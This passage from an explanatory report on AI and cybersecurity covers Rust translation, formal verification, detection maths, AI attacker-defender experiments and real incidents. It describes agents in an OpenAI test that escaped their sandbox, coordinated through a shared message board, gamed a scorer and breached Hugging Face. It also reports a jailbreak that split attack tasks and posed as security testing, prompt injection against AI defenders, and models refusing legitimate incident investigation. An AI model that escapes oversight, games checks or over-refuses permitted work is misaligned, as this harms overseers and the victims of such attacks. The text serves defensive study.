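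The best figures come from Android, where memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google did this mainly by writing new code in Rust, without replacing all its old C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the historical rate in Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, Google had found one such flaw, or 0.2 per million.

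A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but chance alone can't explain the difference. Even if the true average were 5.6 flaws in that much code, the rate would be about 900 times lower than in C and C++. A more serious doubt is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. The figures are also from 2025, before the surge in AI flaw-finding.

Android's programmers place about 4% of their Rust code in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows some risky operations. They need these blocks to control hardware and to work with code in other languages. The one flaw was in unsafe code in a library that reads images. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory manager would have stopped anyone from exploiting it.

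Rust also seems to save work. Google's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and they undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A company may therefore adopt Rust for reasons other than security.

The protection is only partial. Memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, and Rust does not prevent flaws such as missing permission checks.

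### Translating old code with AI

Most old systems software is written in C and C++, and few owners can afford to rewrite it by hand. In 2024 DARPA started the TRACTOR programme ("Translating All C to Rust") to automate the rewriting. In 2026 AI agents translated a large program in days. The program was Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, whose command-line program is downloaded more than 22 million times a month.

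Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents replaced 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it and makes the model that did the work, so he has an interest in the result. The translation went through four main stages:

1. Sumner and the model wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns with Rust ones, and agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
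2. Agents translated the 1,448 files one by one. For each file, two other agents received only the changes and looked for reasons why they were wrong.
3. Agents corrected the code until it compiled.
4. They then fixed failures until Bun's whole test suite passed on every platform.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at the model's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

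The test suite makes more than a million checks, but the translation still introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside an "assert" check in every version of a program, while the Rust command the agents chose removes it from the version users receive. One such check contained a call that did necessary work, so a feature worked for the developers but failed for users. If a program had checked permissions inside an "assert", the translation could have created a security flaw.

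About 4% of the new Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and Bun still relies on large libraries in C and C++. The translation therefore removes many memory errors but not all. It also depended on a test suite that works whatever language Bun is written in. Many old programs have few tests, and for those, agents would first have to work out what the program is supposed to do.

A proof can close some of that gap for small, dangerous pieces of code. Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, chose a routine in the Linux kernel that reads descriptions of video devices. People had found similar memory flaws in the routine in 2008 and 2024, and attackers had used the 2024 flaw to unlock phones. The company's method is to rewrite the routine in safe Rust, check that the new version behaves like the original, and then prove that it is free of that kind of flaw. Routines like this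 are good candidates because they are short and process data that an attacker can choose.

### The dispute over provable safety

Max Tegmark hopes that AI will make proof routine, and he and Steve Omohundro have argued for building "provably safe systems". In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a system that examined a neural network trained to add numbers, worked out its method and wrote an equivalent program. The system then proved that the program added any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. He wants it to be illegal to build AI that matches people's general abilities unless it comes with quantitative safety guarantees. He also helped create the vericoding benchmark.

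Sceptics reply that a proof needs exact rules and an exact description of the starting conditions, and that we have neither for the physical world. Nobody can prove that a molecule is harmless to people, for example, because we have no complete set of rules for biology. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this argument but is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software. He objects to treating such software as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

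This argument is much weaker against software security than against the larger hope. People design processors to follow written rules, and a program can start from a known state, so the xv6 proof could cover every step from switching on the power. The sceptics are still right where software depends on hardware or people. An engineer could prove that a supermarket controller never starts a defrost longer than two hours, but no proof about the controller could guarantee that the food stays cold, because the compressor may break or an employee may leave the door open.

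For security, then, the two sides disagree less about what is possible than about how much of it people will do in time.

### How much code has a proof

No complete count exists, but the share of deployed code with a full proof is almost certainly well below 1%. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes considerable disagreement about whether verification is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. A hundred deployed systems with as much verified code as the original seL4 would total 750,000 lines, less than 2% of the roughly 40 million in the Linux kernel. The kernel is itself a tiny part of the software in use.

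Some verified components protect a great deal of other software, so counting lines understates the benefit. Clawdbytes (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has used Lean to verify Cedar, which decides who may do what in an application, and that Microsoft is using Lean to verify SymCrypt, its encryption library. A flaw in either could affect many services.

The xv6 project gives a very rough idea of what more coverage would cost. Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, but the same usage would have cost far more at public prices. At Bun's prices, the agents' work would have cost about $200,000, assuming the usual pricing in which stored input costs a tenth as much as new input and output costs five times as much as new input. The true figure is probably lower, because cheaper models did some of the work.

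The Linux code that OpenAI searched for flaws is about 420 times the size of xv6. If AI spending and expert time grew in proportion to code size, proving that code correct would take about $84 million of AI use and 235 person-years of expert time. These estimates may be far too low because Linux is much more complicated than xv6. However, later projects could reuse tools, and AI models are improving. A proof would be about 70 times as expensive as OpenAI's search, but nobody would have to repeat it each time a stronger model appeared.

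The shortage of experts looks like a greater obstacle than the cost. Few people can do what Kaashoek and Zeldovich did, and Linux developers change their code every day.

Verifying only part of a system also helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example of an organisation with 200 exposed services, proving half of them free of flaws would cut the chance that at least one offers a way in only from 87% to 63%. The owners would do better to put all 200 behind one small verified gateway that requires a login. An outsider without a password would then have to get past the gateway before exploiting any flaw in the services.

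Isolation can protect old programs in a similar way. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing, unmodified software for controlling several drones inside a virtual machine on seL4. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that keeps a program separate from everything else on the real one. In a simulated surveillance mission that used real flight hardware, the software worked normally while seL4 controlled everything that went in or out. The software could still contain flaws, but an intruder who exploited one would be confined to the virtual machine and the connections the engineers had allowed.

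## AI monitoring and catching an intruder who is already inside

Most networks will keep running unverified software for years, so some intruders will get in. Defenders can still stop them before they steal or damage anything, if they notice the intrusion in time and act on it. Staff at the American agency that intruders entered through GeoServer missed the first alert. An AI system can read every alert within minutes, at any hour.

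### The monitoring loop

Security teams watch a network by repeating five steps:

1. They collect records. Software on each machine notes logins, programs started, files opened and connections to other machines, and sends the records to a central store.
2. They flag the unusual. Fixed rules look for known signs of attack, and statistical models learn what is normal and flag departures from it, such as an accountant's account logging in at 3 a.m. from a warehouse computer.
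3. They investigate. An analyst finds out who owns the account, what else it did that night and whether there is an innocent explanation.
4. They decide whether the evidence justifies acting.
5. They contain the intruder by cutting off a machine, revoking an account, changing passwords or blocking an internet address. Then they go back to the records, because the intruder may have a second way in.

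AI probably helps least with the first step, recording activity, because somebody still has to install the software. It probably helps most with investigation, which is largely searching and reading. An AI agent can gather the records related to an alert much faster than a person can, and many agents can work on different alerts at once. Containment was already quick, because a computer can block an address in seconds once somebody authorises it. AI saves time there mainly if it is allowed to act without waiting for authorisation.

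According to GovCIO Media's *FBI Scales Defensive AI to Strengthen Cybersecurity Operations*, the FBI uses AI to flag anomalies and predict where an intruder will go next, and such systems need skilled staff. SecurityBrief US reports that the company Simbian tested frontier models on real security records, and that the models fell well short of being able to defend a network by themselves. Simbian has a commercial interest in AI-led security work, and newer models may do better.

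Defenders also get very different results from different detection tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, let AI agents attack a copy of its own research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, and that one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials and unexpected traffic.

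### Why false alarms bury the real ones

Almost everything that happens on a network is harmless, which makes attacks hard to pick out. In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed that this base-rate problem makes false alarms the main limit on a detector's usefulness. The share of alerts that are real depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the detector is:

- share of alerts that are real = (hostile events × detection rate) / (hostile events × detection rate + harmless events × false-alarm rate)

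Suppose a network produces ten million events a day, ten of them hostile, and the detector flags 99% of the hostile ones. It then raises about ten real alerts a day, whatever its false-alarm rate. The last column of the table assumes an analyst needs ten minutes per alert.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Analysts' time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,668 hours |
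| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% | 168 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 | 50% | 3 hours |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would keep more than 200 analysts busy for a full working day, and 999 out of every 1,000 alerts would be false. Analysts in that position soon stop reading alerts carefully. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help, since it would add one real alert every ten days.

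AI can help by investigating the alerts before a person sees them. If it correctly dismisses 99.9% of the 10,000 false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones, the staff see about ten false alerts and nine real ones. This is almost as good as having a detector that raises a thousandth as many false alarms. But people will rarely look again at an alert the AI has dismissed, so if an attacker fools the AI, that alert is unlikely to expose them.

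Defenders can also miss some hostile events and still catch an intruder, because one intrusion usually produces several. Suppose all ten hostile events belong to the same intruder. A stricter detector might flag only half of hostile events but raise just one false alarm per ten million harmless events. Staff would get one false alert a day and about five real ones. If the detections are independent, the chance of missing all ten events is about 0.1%, by the earlier formula (1 − d)^k.

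A decoy is a fake server, file or account that no employee has any reason to use. Almost any contact with it is suspicious, so its false-alarm rate can be close to zero even though attacks are rare. An AI system could create many decoys and keep them looking realistic, work that used to take staff time.

### How fast intruders move

Defenders have to complete the loop before the intruder reaches a goal. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's entry to the first lateral movement. In 2025 the average for criminal groups was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that attackers were 65% faster than the year before, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the intruder began extracting data within four minutes of entry. CrowdStrike sells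 monitoring software, and its figures draw on a large number of intrusions but cover only those it sees.

The FBI reported in an alert on 13 November 2026 that some attackers using ARTEX, an AI kit for breaking into networks, went from choosing a target to having administrator-level access in under three hours. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that these were the fastest cases, not an average. This newer figure isn't comparable with the 29 minutes because it includes the time to find a way in.

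ARTEX's developer published it in July 2026 as a tool for testing one's own network. It has no AI model of its own but connects to outside models and uses several agents to scan a network, find weaknesses, steal passwords and move further in. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid edition still circulate. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the internet. According to Hindustan Times, attackers mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models, partly because those models showed no guardrails when a user described the work as security testing.

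The attacks vary widely in scale and success. In South Korea, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as two-factor authentication. In October, others used ARTEX in an attack through ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT firms. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI saying that the attackers tried to log in to more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers' Microsoft 365 environments. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security firm Huntress found at least 162 of those environments compromised, or about 7%.

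The same article reports that a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, so the group's success rate is uncertain. But even a low success rate produces many intrusions when attempts take little effort.

Amazon used decoys to watch ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The Vanguard USA describes the largest campaign Amazon found, in which attackers stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. People ran this campaign, but a rogue AI system could obtain computing power in the same way, without copying itself anywhere.

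Human defenders have often been far slower than these attackers, taking 20 days at the American agency and more than two days at the hacked server in Japan. A well-prepared team can respond much faster. When monitoring flagged data leaving one of AISI's test systems in July 2026, its team began reviewing the agent responsible within minutes. Most organisations don't have people ready to do that at night.

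### Fast but noisy

Current AI attackers are easy to notice. Google's analysts say the tools give up stealth for speed, Hindustan Times reports. When left unchecked, they generate traffic that investigators can spot and leave recognisable traces in their code. They also waste effort on details the models have invented, including targets that don't exist. The FBI likewise found ARTEX noisy, but warned that it moves so fast that defenders have little time to respond. The bureau advises them to watch for bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to passwords or privileges, and large data transfers.

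Google and the FBI can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, so their evidence over-represents noisy attackers and could miss a quiet AI attacker entirely. Google expects attackers' AI tools to become quieter and need less human help as their underlying models improve.

One recent test suggests that AI models' stealth may improve more slowly than their other skills. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% on short tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks. The suite has only 22 tasks in total, so it might have missed a real improvement in evasion, and comparing two models can't establish a trend.

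An intruder who tries harder to avoid detection usually has to work more slowly, which gives defenders more time. A criminal who needs money this month may not want to wait. A rogue AI system might lose less by waiting, since it could work slowly in many networks at once, but it would also have to stay unnoticed for longer in each one.

### Simulated networks without defenders

The best-known measurements of how well AI can move through a network come from two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that AISI built for testing. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model starts both tests with access to the network,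 so they cover the later stages of an intrusion.

The table combines AISI's first results, from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, with its later results, from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Full takeovers, The Last Ones | Full completions, Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | none |
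| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. AISI's first published result for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference between 3 and 6 takeovers, but it is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the later version also completed a range that no earlier model had finished.

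The first version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also limited the computation for each attempt, and expects that models would have done better with more.

These networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. The ranges still lacked active defenders when AISI used them to compare open-weight and closed models in July 2026, though AISI plans to add them.

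Newer models are stronger. In Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

A few researchers have also put defenders into the network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Opus 4.6 attack two realistic networks, first without defenders and then with an AI defender present. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by the firm where most of the researchers work. It had 30 minutes to prepare, a full description of the network and the administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to explore the network for itself.

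| Network | Defender | Machines the attacker controlled | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military exercise | None | 16, some outside the original 15 | about 48 h over several sessions |
| Military exercise | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min, without success |
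| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min, without success |

On the military network, the Opus 4.6 defender spent its head start removing old malware and tightening the firewalls. The attacker's scans and login attempts then set off 4,157 alerts. The defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and finished blocking it 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for another six hours without getting in.

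Those 48 minutes are a great improvement on 20 days, although the defender knew an attack was coming. They are still longer than the 29 minutes that criminals took on average in 2025 to move from one machine to the next. The defender still had enough time because the attacker had not yet entered any machine. If the attacker had entered one straight away and moved at that average pace, it would have reached a second machine before the defender finished blocking it.

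alias2-mini also kept the attacker out of the military network, but it deserves little of the credit. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and existing limits on repeated logins stopped the attacker.

On the company network, the smaller model's defence failed even though it detected the attacker quickly. It noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But the smaller model didn't change important passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. Opus 4.6 changed the passwords, which tripled the time the attacker needed. Perfect patching would not have helped, because even without a defender the attacker exploited no software flaws on this network. It used default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administration tools.

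Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 more contests on a company network and a military one, with the attacking agent told to imitate one of five well-known state-linked hacking groups. The attackers compromised the company network in all ten contests and the military network in none, whichever group they imitated and whichever model defended. The state of the network seems to have mattered more than the defender's AI. A defender that takes over a badly run network 30 minutes before an attack may not have time to fix it.

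Two networks are too few to show which of their differences mattered. The attacks also lasted hours rather than weeks, and both studies used Opus 4.6 as the attacker. These tests cannot show whether the more capable models that have appeared since would help attackers or defenders more.

### What automatic response costs

A defender that can contain an intruder without approval can also shut down healthy machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw an extreme case on a simulated network of 30 machines. Without defenders, the attacker captured 20 of the 30 "flags", the markers it was supposed to find. When AI defenders covered every machine, it captured none, but the defenders did this by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable.

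Whether to cut off a machine on the strength of an alert depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, C the cost of cutting off a healthy machine, and H the harm that cutting off a hacked one prevents. Acting is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

- cut off the machine if p > C / (C + H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is $50,000. If cutting off a laptop by mistake costs $500, the defender should act when the chance of an intruder is above 1%. If cutting off a factory's control server by mistake costs $200,000, the defender should act only when the chance is above 80%. Half the alerts from the detector with one false alarm in a million are right, which is good enough for cutting off laptops automatically but not the control server. When cutting off a machine would be expensive, the defender can begin with a milder step, such as asking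 the user to log in again.

An attacker who wants disruption could also provoke the defender into causing it. If a defending AI shuts down a hospital's servers whenever it suspects an attack, an attacker may only need to act suspiciously to take them offline. Limiting how many machines the AI can cut off in an hour without human approval would reduce the damage but slow the response to a real attack that spreads quickly.

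The monitoring system is an attractive target because it can often see and control every machine. In eight of Balassone and colleagues' ten contests on the company network, the attackers, without being told to, took over the defenders' management tool and used it to send commands to other machines. In the earlier experiment, the defender changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and read one of the new passwords in the system's record of the defender's commands.

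An AI defender adds another weakness because it reads records that the intruder has partly written. The intruder can hide instructions in a file name or a login attempt, hoping the AI will follow them. This is called prompt injection, and Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to subvert AI security agents.

Owners can limit these risks by separating reading from acting. One AI system could read the records without any control over the network. It could then send requests to a small, separate program that accepts only a short list of reversible actions. An intruder who tricked the AI could at worst trigger an action on the list. The program might also be small enough to prove formally that it never does anything else. Before any of this, the owner should protect the monitoring system at least as well as the machines it watches.

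### Whether detection favours the defender

The usual argument for the defender is that detecting an intruder once is enough to stop the intrusion. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add that attackers and defenders can use the same models, so both gain when models improve. They cite an earlier study, by some of the same authors, that found no significant difference between attacking and defending agents in hacking competitions.

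The paper's own results support this only in part. The attacker won on the company network even when both sides used the same model, because the defender's AI didn't make up for factory passwords that nobody had changed.

A more general objection is that the earlier formula ignores speed. It counts every step as a chance to stop the intruder, but an alert helps only if the defenders can respond before the last step ends. Suppose an intrusion has five steps of an hour each, and the defenders have a 50% chance of noticing each step as it finishes. If they need 48 minutes to respond, an alert at any of the first four steps comes early enough, and the intruder succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI cuts each step to ten minutes, the whole attack takes 50 minutes. Defenders alerted at the end of the first step would not respond until minute 58, so the intruder always succeeds, even though the detectors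 are as good as before. Cutting the response time to five minutes would bring the intruder's success rate back down to about 6%.

Detection can therefore keep favouring the defender against a fast AI attacker, but only if the response speeds up too. A five-minute response leaves no time for the kind of board approval that delayed the American agency, so the owner has to decide in advance which machines an AI system may cut off, and accept that it will sometimes cut off the wrong one.

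Response time matters less against a slow, quiet attacker, and the false-alarm rate matters more. A defender who makes the detector more sensitive to catch fainter signs will get more false alarms, and AI investigators will have to dismiss most of them correctly. Defenders who keep good records and use decoys probably still have the advantage, because a slow intruder has to avoid every decoy for weeks. Organisations that keep no records lack this advantage, and many that run old equipment have nobody to watch it.

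## AI agents that broke into real systems, and how they were noticed

In the contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, the defender knew an attack was coming. AI agents have also broken into several real organisations that had no such warning. These break-ins are better evidence of how long defenders take to notice an AI agent and what it takes to stop one.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

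In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

Human operators chose the targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing exploits, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. The operators stepped in perhaps four to six times in each intrusion, mainly to approve the next stage. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

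Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also slowed the operators down by claiming to have passwords that did not work and by presenting public information as secret. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic sees as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 from activity on its service. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts and warned the victims. An AI provider can see many attacks at once, but only if the attackers use its service. It would have missed the parts of exploit_agent that ran on the operator's own machines.

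### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during a test, although nobody had told them to attack the company.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an agent can exploit software flaws. It ran the models without the safeguards used in its public products to see their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. But all the agents could reach Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages and was connected to the internet.

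The tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, also took part.

About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 joined the attack, according to the summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents left notes for one another in Artifactory, using it as a message board. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at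 OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The agents were trying to get a better test score, but accounts of their specific aim differ slightly. Hugging Face thinks they were trying to steal the test solutions. METR's investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a post summarising the investigation, explains that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

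The main events, in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines, were:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns some of its own secrets to an agent |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share the stolen credentials on the message board |
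| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action |

AI agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They also took credentials (passwords and digital keys) for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

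The damage was much smaller than this access allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. The company found no tampering with the models and packages its users download. One agent proposed a change to the company's private code, but the change never reached users. An attacker who wanted to harm users would have had more reason to persist with it.

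### Ordinary weaknesses and unusual speed

The agents used several zero-days, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the seriousness of the intrusion to a shared account that had administrator rights over several clusters because of a configuration mistake. The agents also found a key that let them issue valid identity tokens and another that let them join the company's private network. Patching would not have removed any of these three weaknesses.

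Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the case was mainly a failure of security operations at OpenAI. OpenAI had set up separate sandboxes for models trained to find flaws, then given all the models access to one shared service with a network connection. Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually escape a sandbox, so they put further barriers around it.

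Horatau is probably right that better isolation would have prevented the break-in, but the agents' abilities mattered too. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, blocked the flaw that agents had used earlier, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents had found another way out by 00:06 on 8 July, so the fix delayed them by a day at most.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. On 11 July alone the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. A person could have found the badly configured account, but might have given up after the first thousand failures. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, rather than its methods.

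*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". In the earlier formula for the chance of at least one way in, p has to include mistakes like the shared account as well as software flaws. An attacker that can try every possible way in over a weekend raises p even if the network stays the same.

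The agents also benefited from one another's work. After one learned how to run commands on a Hugging Face server, another, using GPT-5.6, repeated the method on a different server. It got little further because the server's credentials did not allow it, so limiting what each machine's account could do was still an effective barrier at that point.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. By 26 May, agents in other workloads had used Artifactory to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access.

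On 26 June, agents doing ExploitGym tasks gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents continued until their activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down on 4 July. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the credentials the agents had shared, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the importance of the messages between agents, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging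 Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Unlike the staff at the American agency, OpenAI's responders read the alert of 27 June and correctly identified its source. They probably found it less alarming because the agents' job was to attack software. A rogue AI system already working inside a company could benefit from the same mistake, since much of what it does will have an innocent explanation.

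OpenAI's next important alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Agents in one test run had found keys and code left from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. They ran on a different model from the one behind most of the break-in. Agents had also taken a published exploit for a recent Linux flaw and adapted it to the machine running their sandbox.

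The agents moved faster than OpenAI responded. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they had stolen further credentials and were using them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of the underlying machine. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face when it contacted the company on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this conversation as when OpenAI realised that both companies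 were investigating the same incident.

Shutting everything down took longer. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had stopped all work involving that family of research models, but it found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI owned the models and the computers, and nothing in its account suggests that the models resisted the shutdown.

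### What AI contributed to the detection

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to help sort its security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the break-in. This is one of the few public cases in which AI helped defenders notice an AI attacker on a real network.

The AI system did not notice the attack quickly enough to prevent the theft. The attacker first obtained secrets from the server early on a Saturday. The last recorded action came about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after Hugging Face's staff had cut off network access. The company has not published the exact time of detection, so the AI system may have recognised the attack well before the end.

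Several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not rate them as serious enough or connect them in time, according to noze. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay. An AI system that reads alerts around the clock helps little unless someone acts promptly on its conclusions.

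The agents' traffic was also hard to recognise. They passed commands and results through public services, including datasets on Hugging Face's own website, and encrypted much of the content. A simple search of the logs later found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

SANS, which trains security professionals, notes that each early probe looked too minor to report to senior staff. It recommends planting many decoys, because AI agents have trouble telling fake credentials from real ones. The break-in gives this advice some support. The agents collected credentials wherever they found them and quickly tested them, so a fake key in the right place might have exposed them on the first day.

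AI was more clearly useful after the attack. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the attack and list the stolen credentials. It says this took hours instead of days.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models Hugging Face tried first, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and attack records from leaving the organisation.

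The investigators also had some luck. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered many of the records from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. A more careful attacker might have left fewer records there.

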